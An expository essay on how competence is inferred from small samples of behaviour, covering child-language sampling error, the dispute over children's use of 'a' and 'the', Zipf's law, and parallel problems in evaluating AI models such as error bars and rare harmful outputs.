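# Inferring competence from samples of behaviour: sampling error, speaker choice and the gap between performance and capability

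## Competence, performance and the inference from one to the other

Linguists, psychologists and AI researchers often want to know what a speaker or system can do, but usually they have only a sample of what it did. They record a child at play, a student speaking a second language, an ape using signs or a language model answering test questions, and infer an ability from the record. The inference can fail in several ways, and long disputes about children's grammar, animal language and AI have centred on such failures.

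If a two-year-old says "a ball" five times and "the horse" twice in an hour of recording, but never "the ball", the recording doesn't show whether she knows that she could say it. An adult who can say "a ball" and "the horse" can also say "the ball" and "a horse", because an adult knows that "a" and "the" are the same kind of word and go in front of nouns. The child may know this too, and may have had no reason to talk about a particular ball during that hour. Or she may have learned "a ball" and "the horse" as two separate phrases, the way a tourist learns "good morning", without knowing that the words in them can be recombined.

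Determiners are words such as "a", "the" and "this" that introduce a noun. A corpus is a recorded and transcribed collection of speech, signing or text; a child-language corpus typically holds some hours of talk between a child and a parent. Researchers who count words in a corpus distinguish types, which are distinct words, from tokens, which are single occurrences of a word. The girl's seven phrases contain seven noun tokens but only two noun types. The counts are meant to reveal productivity, the ability to form correct combinations that one has not heard. Even "the ball" on tape would be weak evidence of productivity, since she has surely heard somebody say it.

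### Knowledge and its use

The distinction between competence and performance goes back to *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* by the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965), which defined competence as the speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker whose memory had no limits and whose attention never wandered. Real people abandon sentences, break rules they know and change their plan halfway through, so a record of natural speech contains much that the speaker's own grammar does not allow. Chomsky added that a child learning a language, like a linguist studying one, must work out a system of rules from other people's imperfect speech.

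The record also leaves out much that the grammar allows. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". He argued that the rules of English generate this sentence just as they generate the version that keeps "called up" together, but people avoid it because it is clumsy. He called it grammatical but low in acceptability, and he doubted that any practical test could settle what is grammatical. Asking the speaker would not settle it either, because in his view people can be wrong about the rules they follow.

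Critics object that separating competence from performance protects claims about competence too well from the evidence. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith (2002), in *A tale of two theories*, favour the view that linguistic knowledge and linguistic processing are aspects of the same thing. On this view, how often a child has heard a form and how well she remembers it are part of what she knows, rather than separate influences on how she uses it. It follows that a competence that never shows in use explains nothing about the child, and that no recording could count against a theorist's claim if every missing form can be blamed on memory or attention. This objection seems right about a competence that nobody could ever observe, but it has much less force against someone who predicts that the missing form will appear in a longer recording or an easier task, and most of the disputed claims are of that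 kind.

### Two accounts of what the child knows

Generativists, who follow Chomsky, hold that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of abstract categories and principles general enough to fit any human language. A child has to learn the words and idioms of her own language and connect them to the categories she already has. The innate part does not change with age (the "continuity assumption"), so generativists can describe a toddler's "I wanna play" with the same grammar as an adult's. On this account, the girl on the tape can have the category of determiner from her first word combinations, and she needs to learn which English sounds belong to it. If "the ball" is missing, a generativist looks first for an explanation in the sample or in limits on her performance. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith object that nobody has satisfactorily explained how a child would connect the innate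 grammar to the language around her.

Constructivist, or "usage-based", accounts do not assume an innate grammar. They hold that children start with concrete pieces of language, such as single words, whole phrases like "I-wanna-do-it", and frames with a gap, like "Where's-the ___", and gradually and unevenly build abstract categories from them. Crain and Thornton (2012), who oppose this approach, stress that it relies on general learning mechanisms, also used for counting or reading, which draw on statistical regularities in what the child hears. On this account, "the ball" may be missing from the girl's speech because she does not yet have a category of determiner. Constructivists and nativists have argued since the 1990s over how many nouns two-year-olds use with both "a" and "the".

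Both sides agree that children end up with the categories, but they disagree about where the categories come from and when, and so about how much weight to give a gap in a child's speech. Tomasello (2000), in *Do young children have adult syntactic competence?*, argued that young children's lack of creativity with verbs is hard to attribute to performance. In the typical experiment, an adult teaches a child an invented verb in one kind of sentence ("The ball's gaffing") and then tries to get her to use it in another ("He's gaffing the ball"). Children under three mostly do not. Shyness about new words does not explain this, since children of that age use new nouns freely. They can also put a new verb into a transitive sentence (one with an object) once they have heard it in another transitive sentence. And they do as badly at acting out "He's gaffing the ball" with toys as they do at saying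 it. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith concede that none of these controls is perfect, but think that together they rule out the most obvious performance explanations.

Cynthia Fisher's reply, *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition* (2002), disputed the premise that anyone with a solid category of verbs would use a new verb in sentences she had not heard it in. Adults know that verbs differ in the sentences they allow (one can giggle but cannot giggle somebody), and a child who has noticed this has a reason not to use a new verb in new ways. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith answered that they had chosen verb meanings for which English allows both transitive and intransitive sentences. They also made a partial concession about other experiments, in which two-year-olds who hear a transitive sentence with an unknown verb look at the film in which one character acts on another. They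 suggested that perhaps a weak representation of the pattern is enough for looking, while speaking takes a stronger one. If that is correct, there may be no plain yes-or-no answer to whether a child has the pattern, because the result will depend on the task.

### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can conclude that someone lacks an ability because they did not show it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. Poor motor control would explain this just as well as ignorance of gravity would. So psychologists devised a test that doesn't require infants to use their hands. They staged a puppet show in which an object either rests on a surface or floats in mid-air, and found that infants stare longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

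A researcher can also mistakenly credit someone with an ability after seeing behaviour that resembles it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions the tutor reuses. The girl on the tape could mislead a researcher in the same way, because "Where's the horse?" is grammatical English but she may have learned it as a single phrase.

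Wrongly denying an ability and wrongly crediting one call for different evidence. Recording for longer or making the task easier helps to correct a wrong denial, because a single clear success can overturn it. More recording does almost nothing to correct a wrong credit, because a child who has memorised "Where's the horse?" will go on saying it correctly in every recording. The researcher needs a test that would give different results for the real ability and for whatever might be standing in for it, such as one that uses a noun the child has never met or is given by another tutor. Correcting one error can also cause the other. Help with a task removes obstacles, but with enough help the child is only repeating the experimenter's answer.

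Sometimes an ability is still missing after researchers remove the obvious obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but at first their vocal tract could explain that. Researchers then raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes that we "might feel safer" in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence. The cautious wording is appropriate because this was one animal, and the vocal tract may not have been the only obstacle.

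### Carrying the distinction to machines

Firestone is mainly concerned with image-recognition networks, which make errors that look absurd to people. One network confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes a crossword puzzle. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "some grey stripes". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance. Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each the version of the task that suits it. Some differences remain in such comparisons. Nine networks of the time scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that has only two possible answers and that people find trivial.

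Describing a machine's competence as "knowledge" can seem to assume that it has a human mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore redefine the terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour fits some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but are slow to consider that its failure may have some other cause than a lack of competence. With people, researchers do both. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model receives the word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters. They compare this to a limit on eyesight, and it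 would be odd to conclude much about a model's reasoning from it.

Raphaël Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that a model's actual output should not be measured against an idealised human. Either human slips are mere performance errors, in which case some of the model's slips should be excused too, or the gap between human competence and human performance is narrower than generativists suppose, in which case human errors under matched conditions should also count.

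In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell lists reasons why high benchmark scores overstate what models can do. Test questions often appear in the training data, and even when only similar questions appear there, a model may be able to piece together an answer from them.

Researchers can examine and alter a machine's internal states, which gives them a kind of evidence about competence that they cannot get from a two-year-old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had shown it a board or told it the rules. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.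 This is much better evidence of competence than a list of legal moves, which the network might have memorised. Such evidence is rare. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this work requires access to a model's internals and has mostly covered small models and narrow tasks.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, reach their answer by rejecting simpler ones. They argue that one correct output is not enough, because a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random could give a correct answer by chance, and nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. A stricter criterion is reliable success under at least one set of conditions, which allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another. Harding and Sharadin take this to be the working notion in machine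 learning, but they think it is still too permissive. In one of their examples, Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen these vases before, with their labels. Similarly, if a user tells a language model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything.

So they add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", and leave open whether the word really applies. Roughly, a model can add if it would reliably get sums right when it tried.

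An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to add by varying the question. If it is trying, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to answer 57 also gives 57 for 24 + 34, so it is not trying to add. The evaluator discards such answers and counts successes among the rest. This method usefully separates willingness from ability. Developers train models on human preferences to stop them producing hate speech, yet people can still obtain it with the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training changed how often the model tries, but not its ability.

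An obvious objection to such an account is that it can't be tested until someone specifies what counts as trying and which conditions are suitable. If evaluators may dismiss any failure as a non-attempt, they can credit every model with every capability. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by asking evaluators to fix the test for trying in advance, and their test does allow a model to try and fail. But they admit that the test doesn't always work. In translation, for instance, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves no harmless rewording to check. Behaviour also doesn't settle what a model is trying to do. Suppose a model answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the questions are worded. It passes the test equally well as a model that tries to add and always fails, or as one that tries to give the sum plus one and always succeeds.

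Since one good prompt is enough to establish an ability and nobody can try all prompts, the account makes abilities fairly easy to prove and very hard to disprove. The elicitation gap is AI evaluators' term for the difference between what a test shows and what better prompting, tools or training would show. Allowing any choice of conditions also allows prompts that contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin rely on the requirement that the model try to do the task to rule out such prompts, which makes the account depend even more on trying, the vaguer of its two notions. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can no longer write hate speech. To handle this case, they suggest also requiring that some action practically available to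 the model would bring about the result.

Anyone who says that the two-year-old would have said "the ball" if she had tried must likewise specify what trying means. Here it would mean wanting to mention a ball that she and her mother already had in mind, when "it" or "that one" would not be clear enough. A transcript rarely shows whether such a moment came up, and an hour of play may not contain one.

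## Small samples: missed forms and unstable error rates

Recordings are more likely to miss a form that a child uses if she uses it rarely or if the researcher records little of her speech. Tomasello and Stahl (2004), in *Sampling children's spontaneous speech*, used a model based on these two quantities to estimate how much of a child's use of a form a recording schedule will capture, how likely a single recording is to contain the form, how reliable a frequency calculated from the recordings is, and at what age the form will seem to emerge.

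### The chance of recording a rare form

In the model, uses of a form follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur at a steady average rate and that one use doesn't affect the chance of another. Let λ be the expected number of uses in a recording, which is the hourly rate times the hours recorded. The chance of recording no uses is e^(−λ), so the chance of recording at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Suppose that a child is awake for 70 hours a week and uses a form seven times a week, so the hourly rate is 0.1. One hour of recording then has a 9.5% chance of containing the form, ten hours have a 63% chance, and 30 hours have a 95% chance.

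A researcher who visits this child for an hour every week has about an even chance of not hearing the form in the first seven visits. If the child began to use it just before the first visit, the researcher would then date its emergence almost two months late. Recordings are also a poor guide to how often the child uses the form. Ten hours should contain one use on average, but under the model there is a 37% chance of none, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Scaled up to a week, these counts would give estimates of zero, 7, 14 or at least 21 uses.

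Child-language researchers have traditionally recorded a child for an hour every week or two. *Using corpora* (Stoll and Lieven, 2010) puts this at 26 to 52 hours a year, or 1–2% of what the child says. *The effect of sampling on estimates of lexical specificity and error rates* (Rowland and Fletcher, 2006) reports that Tomasello and Stahl showed such schedules are unlikely to capture errors that a child makes once a day, even over a year. By the formula, 52 weekly hours have a 99% chance of catching at least one such error, so this cannot mean that all of them would be missed. But the researcher would catch only about five out of 365, which is too few to tell whether the errors were becoming rarer.

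In real conversation, uses of a form cluster more than the model assumes. A child playing shops may say "how much" six times in ten minutes and then not again for days. If the seven weekly uses in the example all came in one short burst, a recorded hour would have about a 1.4% chance of including any of them, and ten hours about 14%. Topics can also last for a whole session. *Sampling naturalistic data* (Perfors, 2006) describes a conference talk by Rowland, who found that four one-hour recordings of different conversations gave more accurate estimates than a single four-hour recording.

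Tommerdahl and Kilpatrick (2014), in *The reliability of morphological analyses in language samples*, recorded 23 English-speaking children, aged two and a half to three and a half, twice within a week and compared how often each child used forms such as the past tense in the two recordings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement for the past tense and two other forms was no higher than 0.52, even with 200 utterances from each recording. Several structures that the children could produce did not appear in a 200-utterance sample. Samples of 200 utterances were also not significantly more reliable than samples of 100. Doubling the sample should have helped if random misses were the only problem, so the two conversations probably differed in other ways too. However, 23 children may be too few to reveal a modest improvement.

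Hours are a crude measure of sample size because some children talk much more than others. In a Dutch study, *Consonant inventories in the spontaneous speech of young children*, Van Severen, van den Berg and colleagues (2011) selected an hour of speech from each of 30 toddlers. The most talkative child produced 1,438 more words in that hour than the least talkative, so they measured sample size in consonants instead. If a consonant makes up a proportion p of all the consonants a child produces, the number of consonants needed to observe it at least once with confidence C is N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For a consonant that makes up 10% of the total, 95% confidence requires a sample of 29 consonants.

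### Lara's questions

A small sample can miss a form altogether, or it may contain too few attempts at the form to calculate how often a child gets it wrong. Rowland and Fletcher studied this second problem with a girl called Lara, aged two years and eight months. For 23 days her parents and grandparents wrote down the questions she asked with words such as "what", "where" and "why". Rowland and Fletcher added questions that were on eight hours of tape but missing from the diary, which gave them 613 in all. To imitate shorter recordings, they then drew seven separate random samples of each of three sizes: 72 questions for four hours, 36 for two and 18 for one.

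In an inversion error, the child does not properly move the auxiliary verb in front of the subject, as in "where he does go?" or "where does he does go?". Lara made such errors in 3.43% of her questions overall, but in 20% (11 of 54) of her questions with "do" or a modal verb such as "can" or "will". These made up 9% of her questions but contained about half of her inversion errors. Nearly half of her questions used "be" as the main verb, as in "where's Daddy?", and the error rate for those was 1.43%.

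The seven one-hour samples gave inversion error rates of 0, 0, 0, 0, 33, 50 and 100% for questions with "do" and modals. A researcher who had only one of the samples with no errors would have concluded that Lara had mastered these questions, while one who had only the sample with a 100% error rate would have concluded that she could not form them at all. Two-hour samples also ranged from 0 to 100%, and four-hour samples from 12 to 57%. Eighteen questions contain on average fewer than two with "do" or a modal, so a single extra error can change the rate greatly. If a child makes errors in 20% of such questions, there is a 64% chance that two of them will contain no error.

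Rowland and Fletcher suggest averaging over several small samples. Averaging seven one-hour samples gave an estimate of 26%, fairly close to the true 20%. Those samples amount to about seven hours of recording, so averaging does not save any work. But it lets a researcher combine short recordings of several children, provided the aim is to estimate a rate for the group rather than for any one child.

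Even the diary leaves the error rate uncertain, since 11 errors in 54 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 33% if the questions are independent. Rowland and Fletcher estimate that the diary contains 80% of the questions Lara asked in those weeks, but this is hard to reconcile with the tapes. She asked 143 questions in eight recorded hours, and at that rate she would have asked 613 in 34 hours. She may have asked more questions than usual while she was being taped, or the adults may have missed many. Errors of all kinds, including left-out words, occurred in 42% of the full collection but only 29% of the taped questions, perhaps because a parent taking notes notices "where he does go?" more readily than "what's that?". Missed questions do not affect the comparison between sample sizes, since the small samples came from the same collection.

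### A restricted child or a small sample?

Constructivists often support their account by showing that a few frames cover most of what young children say. For questions, a frame is a question word plus an auxiliary and a gap, such as "where are ___". But a few words make up most of anybody's speech, so a few frames would cover many of an adult's questions too. Many researchers also suspected that small samples make children look more repetitive than they are.

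Rowland and Fletcher tested this by calculating the percentage of Lara's correct questions that fitted her three most frequent frames. The figure was 76% in the diary. The one-hour samples, with only 12 correct questions each, also averaged 76%, but ranged from 50 to 92%. Individual samples could therefore make her questions look more or less restricted than they were in the diary, but on average they did not exaggerate the restriction.

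To find out whether 76% is unusual, Rowland and Fletcher compared Lara with her mother. They took questions the mother asked in later recordings, kept only those with question words and auxiliaries that Lara also used, and drew random samples of the same size as Lara's. In samples of 101 questions, which matched Lara's eight hours of tape, the mother's three most frequent frames covered 34 to 48% of questions, compared with 67% for Lara's. Lara used 19 different frames, while her mother used an average of 26. From the one-hour samples alone, they would not have claimed a difference, because the ranges overlapped heavily (50 to 92% for Lara and 33 to 75% for her mother).

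The eight-hour result is good evidence that Lara's questions were more restricted than her mother's for some reason other than sample size or vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about her grammar, because a two-year-old may want to ask "what's that?" more often than her mother does. The one-hour result shows why finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. With only 12 questions from each speaker, a researcher could easily have concluded that the child and the adult had the same abilities.

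### Averages that hide a weak spot

Lara's 3.43% is correct for her questions overall, but it mostly reflects the questions she asked most often. Two Spanish-speaking children, Juan and Lucía, show the same pattern with verb endings. *Comparing Different Models of the Development of Verb Inflection* reports that Juan used the wrong ending for the subject in 4.6% of present-tense contexts and Lucía in 3.9%. When the subject was "they" or another third person plural, the rates were 33.9% and 46.4%. In the third person singular, which made up more than half of all the contexts, the rate was 0.7% for both children.

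Generativists have taken low overall error rates as a sign that children know the system of endings from early on. Stoll and Lieven think that the children know some frequent forms and use the third person singular when they are unsure. A child who did this would make almost no mistakes in the third person singular, whether or not she understood agreement, so her score there could not distinguish the two accounts. Her errors in the plural could, but there are few plurals to count. Lucía's plural error rate of 46.4% comes from only 28 contexts. Stoll and Lieven present an earlier count that found a rate of 66.7% in 48 contexts, although her overall error rate differed by only half a percentage point between the two counts.

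A similar problem prolonged a dispute about the English past tense. Children who can say "went" sometimes say "goed", adding the regular ending to an irregular verb. In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues found that such errors were a small proportion of their data. They relied on overall rates, arguing that small samples give unreliable rates for rare verbs. Michael Maratsos replied in 2000 that overall rates are misleading too. Suppose a child uses common irregular verbs 90 times without error and rarer ones ten times with five errors. Her overall error rate is 5%, but her error rate for the rarer verbs is 50%. Each side had a sound objection to the other's figures, and ordinary recordings did not contain enough rare verbs to settle the matter.

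The dispute was also about how quickly the errors stop. Marcus held that children have a rule that adds "-ed" and a separate memory for irregular forms. Once a child has learned "went", that memory blocks the rule for "go", so the errors should disappear quickly. On the rival account, one learning process handles both regular and irregular verbs, and the errors fade slowly. Lieven and Behrens (2012), in *Dense Sampling*, explain that Maratsos calculated from sparse recordings that slow fading was more likely, and that a much denser record of one boy, Thomas, later confirmed his calculations.

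How often a researcher observes a child can determine whether a change seems sudden. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, took daily records of 32 motor skills in infants and deleted days to imitate less frequent visits. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks before the skill became stable. In the simulated monthly records, the same infant seemed to go from not standing to standing in a single step. The records lost much of their detail when the gaps were longer than a week. The study covered motor skills, not verbs, but a researcher who records a child's speech once a month could similarly mistake a long period of alternation between "goed" and "went" for a single switch.

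### Recording more

Dense recording is the most direct remedy. Most of the projects that Lieven and Behrens describe recorded children for five or ten hours a week, which they estimate is 7–15% of what a child says. At five hours a week, it takes six weeks instead of 30 to have a 95% chance of recording the once-a-day form from the earlier example. A dense corpus also makes it easier to tell whether a child has memorised a complicated sentence. Lieven and colleagues searched 28 hours of earlier speech and traced 58–92% of four two-year-olds' new utterances to something the child had already said, either word for word or with one substitution.

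Dense sampling is slow and expensive. Yamaguchi (2018), in *What is a representative language sample for word and sound acquisition?*, estimates that transcribing one hour of speech in both spelling and pronunciation takes up to 30 hours. The dense projects transcribed in ordinary spelling only. They paid each family the equivalent of half a clerical salary, and still had only a handful of children, from families willing to organise their lives around the recordings. The parents mostly recorded at home, during play, snacks or reading. More hours of the same activities make the estimates for those activities more precise, but reveal little about how a child talks to strangers or in a new place.

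Some forms are too rare to appear even in a large sample. Katherine Demuth, a linguist who studies Sesotho, a language of southern Africa, looked for a construction in which a verb has two objects. She reports in *Exploiting corpora for language acquisition research* that certain versions of it never occurred in 98 hours of speech by children and adults, so she and her colleagues had to run experiments. Four-year-olds put the two objects in the right order more often than chance, but eight-year-olds still did worse than adults, and children did not perform like adults until they were twelve.

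### What zero occurrences rule out

A count of zero does limit how common an event can be. If the event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The formula for the Dutch consonants uses the same relationship. Catching a form with frequency p takes about 3/p trials, so missing it in n trials suggests a frequency below about 3/n.

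For Demuth's 98 hours, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.03 uses an hour, or two in a 70-hour week. People who used the construction twice a week could therefore have produced 98 hours of speech without it. With very few trials, the exact calculation is necessary. If one of Lara's one-hour samples contained two questions with "do" or a modal and no errors, the upper limit on her error rate would be 78%.

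Each trial must be an occasion on which the form or error could have occurred. A thousand utterances without an inversion error are no evidence about inversion if none of them is a question. The trials must also be independent. Ten repetitions of "where's Daddy?" in one game are closer to one trial than to ten.

AI evaluators need the same calculation when they test whether a model will do something harmful. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 dangerous requests. The upper limit on its rate of compliance is 3%, so it could give as many as 30,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. A model that complies with 1% of such requests would refuse all 100 in the test 37% of the time. An evaluator would need three million refusals in a row to lower the limit to one in a million. The evidence would be weaker if the 100 requests were really ten requests, each worded ten ways.

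Error bars, which show how far chance could have moved a score, can be misleadingly narrow when the sample is small. Evaluators usually calculate them as the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, it gives an error bar of zero width, as if the model's true score were certain to be 100%. The rule of three, by contrast, gives an error rate of up to 15%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the usual method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but makes error bars much too narrow for small, specialised ones. They recommend other methods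 that are nearly as easy to use.

A large benchmark can also contain only a small sample of a particular skill. A model that scores 96% on 1,000 questions may have failed all 40 that require that skill, just as Lara's overall rate hid her trouble with "do". An evaluator who looks at those 40 separately needs the wider error bars of a 40-question sample.

Evaluators can estimate how likely a language model was to give a particular answer even if the model did not give that answer, which is impossible with a child. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer will usually look harmless when an evaluator tries it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each prompt and found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows. By extending the trend, they could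 forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. This is a considerable improvement on merely recording that no harmful answers appeared, but it assumes that users draw at random from the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators, which is not true of someone who keeps refining one prompt until it produces a harmful answer.

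## Skewed word frequencies and the dispute over "a" and "the"

Two-year-olds learning English make almost no mistakes with "a" and "the". Generativists and constructivists explain this differently, and errors are too rare to show which explanation is right. Both sides have therefore counted how many nouns a child uses with each of the two words. Most of the argument has been about how to interpret a low count.

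### From correct order to overlap

In 1986 the psychologist Virginia Valian examined the speech of six children aged between two years and two years five months. She credited a child with the category of determiner if the child put determiners in front of adjectives and nouns, never used one alone as a whole utterance and never used two in a row, as in "kick the my ball". All six children met these criteria.

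Pine and Martindale replied in 1996 that a child could meet Valian's criteria without having a determiner category. Suppose she has learned two frames, "That's a ___" for naming things and "On the ___" for saying where they are. Everything she says with them will be grammatical, even if she has no idea that "a" and "the" are related. Pine, Freudenthal and colleagues (2013) describe this in *Do young children have adult-like syntactic categories?* as an objection to Valian's method. It showed that her criteria could not rule out such frames, not that children rely on them.

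Pine and Martindale proposed a stricter measure, the overlap score. It is the share of the nouns a speaker uses with "a" or "the" in a sample that she uses with both. A girl who says "a ball", "the horse" and "the ball" has used two nouns, one of them with both determiners, so she scores 50%. They reasoned that a child with the category can transfer what she learns about one determiner to the other. They asked whether children scored lower than adults. They did not treat any particular score as proof of a category, because even the child with two frames will sometimes use the same noun in both, once to name a thing and once to say that something is on it.

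At first, the children scored lower than the adults. In recordings of seven children aged about two, the children averaged about 16% and the adults talking to them about 30%. When Pine and Martindale added recordings made two months later, the figures were 33% and 44%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In 1997 Pine and Lieven analysed the first 400 different utterances of each of 11 children. Meylan, Frank and Levy (2013) report in *Modeling the Development of Determiner Productivity in Children's Early Speech* that the scores ranged from 0 to 23%. Pine and Lieven found very little evidence that the children knew anything about how the determiners were related, so they saw no reason to credit the children with a determiner category.

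### Nouns that could not overlap

Valian, Stephanie Solt and John Stewart replied in 2009. Their main point was that a noun which occurs only once in a sample cannot occur with both determiners, whatever the speaker knows. The chance of seeing both rises only gradually with more uses. If a speaker uses "a" and "the" equally often and at random, the chance that n uses of a noun all have "a" is (1/2)^n, and the same is true for "the". The chance of seeing both is therefore 1 − 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 50% for two uses, 75% for three and 88% for four. A fully competent speaker who used every noun twice would score only 50% on average.

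Children in the earlier studies had few such chances. Five of Pine and Lieven's 11 children scored zero, but each of those five had used only four to nine different nouns with a determiner. Valian and her colleagues also noted that the adults' scores in the 1996 study had risen from 30% to 44% in two months. Adults do not acquire the category of determiner in that time, so the larger sample must have raised their scores, and it could have raised the children's scores too. Meylan and colleagues later found that overlap rose with sample size in four other children and their parents, and that sample size predicted overlap better than age did.

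Valian, Solt and Stewart then compared 21 children, aged from one year ten months to two years eight months, with their mothers. The samples averaged 764 usable utterances per child and about as many per mother. Overlap for "a" and "the" was 10.5% for the children and 10.9% for the mothers. Two of the mothers scored below 5%, though nobody supposes that they lacked the category. In each group, about 60% of the nouns used with a determiner appeared with one only once.

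The researchers also widened the measure to all determiners, including words such as "my" and "some", and counted a noun as overlapping if it occurred with any two of them. The children scored 22% and the mothers 24%, and in both groups overlap was higher for nouns they used more often. The children used more than one determiner with 42% of the nouns that occurred twice, 64% of those that occurred four times and 84% of those that occurred six or more times. The mothers' figures were 45%, 79% and 87%. Valian and her colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the mothers' larger stock of determiners, 23 on average against the children's 12.

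To remove that advantage, they matched each child with her mother. They kept only the determiners and nouns that both had used, and deleted surplus uses at random until each noun occurred equally often in both sets. The children then scored 19.4% and the mothers 20.4%. Without the nouns that occurred only once, the scores were 54.9% and 59.4%, and again the difference was not significant. But this is weak evidence that there was no difference. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the mothers' true advantage could have been as large as 12 points.

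Pine and colleagues object that the wider measure makes overlap too easy to achieve. A child who had only the frames "That's a ___" and "my ___" would get credit for every noun she used in both, even if she never connected "a" with "the". The comparison limited to "a" and "the" would have been more revealing, but Valian and her colleagues had not matched the nouns in it.

They did check for frames directly, defining a frame as any word or phrase that a child used before the same determiner at least three times, such as "in the" or "that's a". Frames accounted for 25% of the children's determiners but only 12% of those produced by the five least advanced children, whereas constructivists would expect beginners to depend on frames most. Removing the frames lowered overlap only from 21.8% to 19.8%. However, a child who produces few determiners has few chances to use any frame three times, so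 the low figure for beginners may be another effect of small samples.

### Zipf's law

The linguist Charles Yang argued that overlap must be low in any ordinary sample, and calculated how low. He started from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. *Who's Afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?* (Yang, 2010) illustrates this with the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed American English in which "the" occurs about 70,000 times and "of", the second most common word, about 36,000 times. More than 40% of the different words in the corpus occur only once.

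We can't learn anything about grammar from Zipf's law alone. Yang repeats Chomsky's 1958 observation that cutting English text at every letter "e" instead of at the spaces may produce strings that fit the law even better than real words do. Yang used the law only as a convenient way to estimate how often each noun appears.

If a sample contains N different nouns, the noun with rank r has probability p = 1/(r × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 100 nouns, H is about 5.19, so the most frequent noun makes up 19% of all noun uses, the tenth 1.9% and the hundredth 0.19%. A sample of 200 phrases should contain about 39 uses of the first noun, four of the tenth and probably none of the hundredth.

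### The score to expect from a competent speaker

Yang compares a speaker who has the full category to someone drawing marbles from two urns. For each phrase she draws a determiner from one urn and a noun from the other, and neither draw affects the other. Let S be the number of phrases in the sample, p the probability of a particular noun, and d₁ and d₂ the probabilities of the two determiners. The noun can fail to overlap in three ways:

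- It never occurs. Each phrase misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance of this is (1 − p)^S.
- It occurs only with the first determiner. The chance that no phrase combines it with the second is (1 − d₂p)^S. This includes the samples in which the noun never occurs, so the chance is (1 − d₂p)^S − (1 − p)^S.
- It occurs only with the second determiner. By the same argument, the chance is (1 − d₁p)^S − (1 − p)^S.

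Subtracting all three from 1 gives the chance that the noun occurs with both:

E = 1 + (1 − p)^S − (1 − d₁p)^S − (1 − d₂p)^S

Yang sets the determiner probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, the proportions that Zipf's law gives for two items. In real samples, a noun's more frequent determiner outnumbers the other by more than two to one, but he reports that the exact ratio hardly changes the result.

In a sample of 40 phrases, a noun with a probability of 0.05 should occur twice on average. It has a 13% chance of never occurring, a 38% chance of occurring only with the more frequent determiner and a 13% chance of occurring only with the other, which leaves about a 36% chance that it occurs with both. Doubling the sample to 80 phrases raises that chance to 69%, although the speaker's knowledge has not changed.

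The expected overlap score is the average of E over all N nouns. For 100 nouns and 200 phrases it is only 21%, because the few frequent nouns are almost certain to overlap and the many rare ones are almost certain not to. Since Zipf's law gives the probabilities, a researcher can calculate the expected score from only the number of phrases and the number of different nouns.

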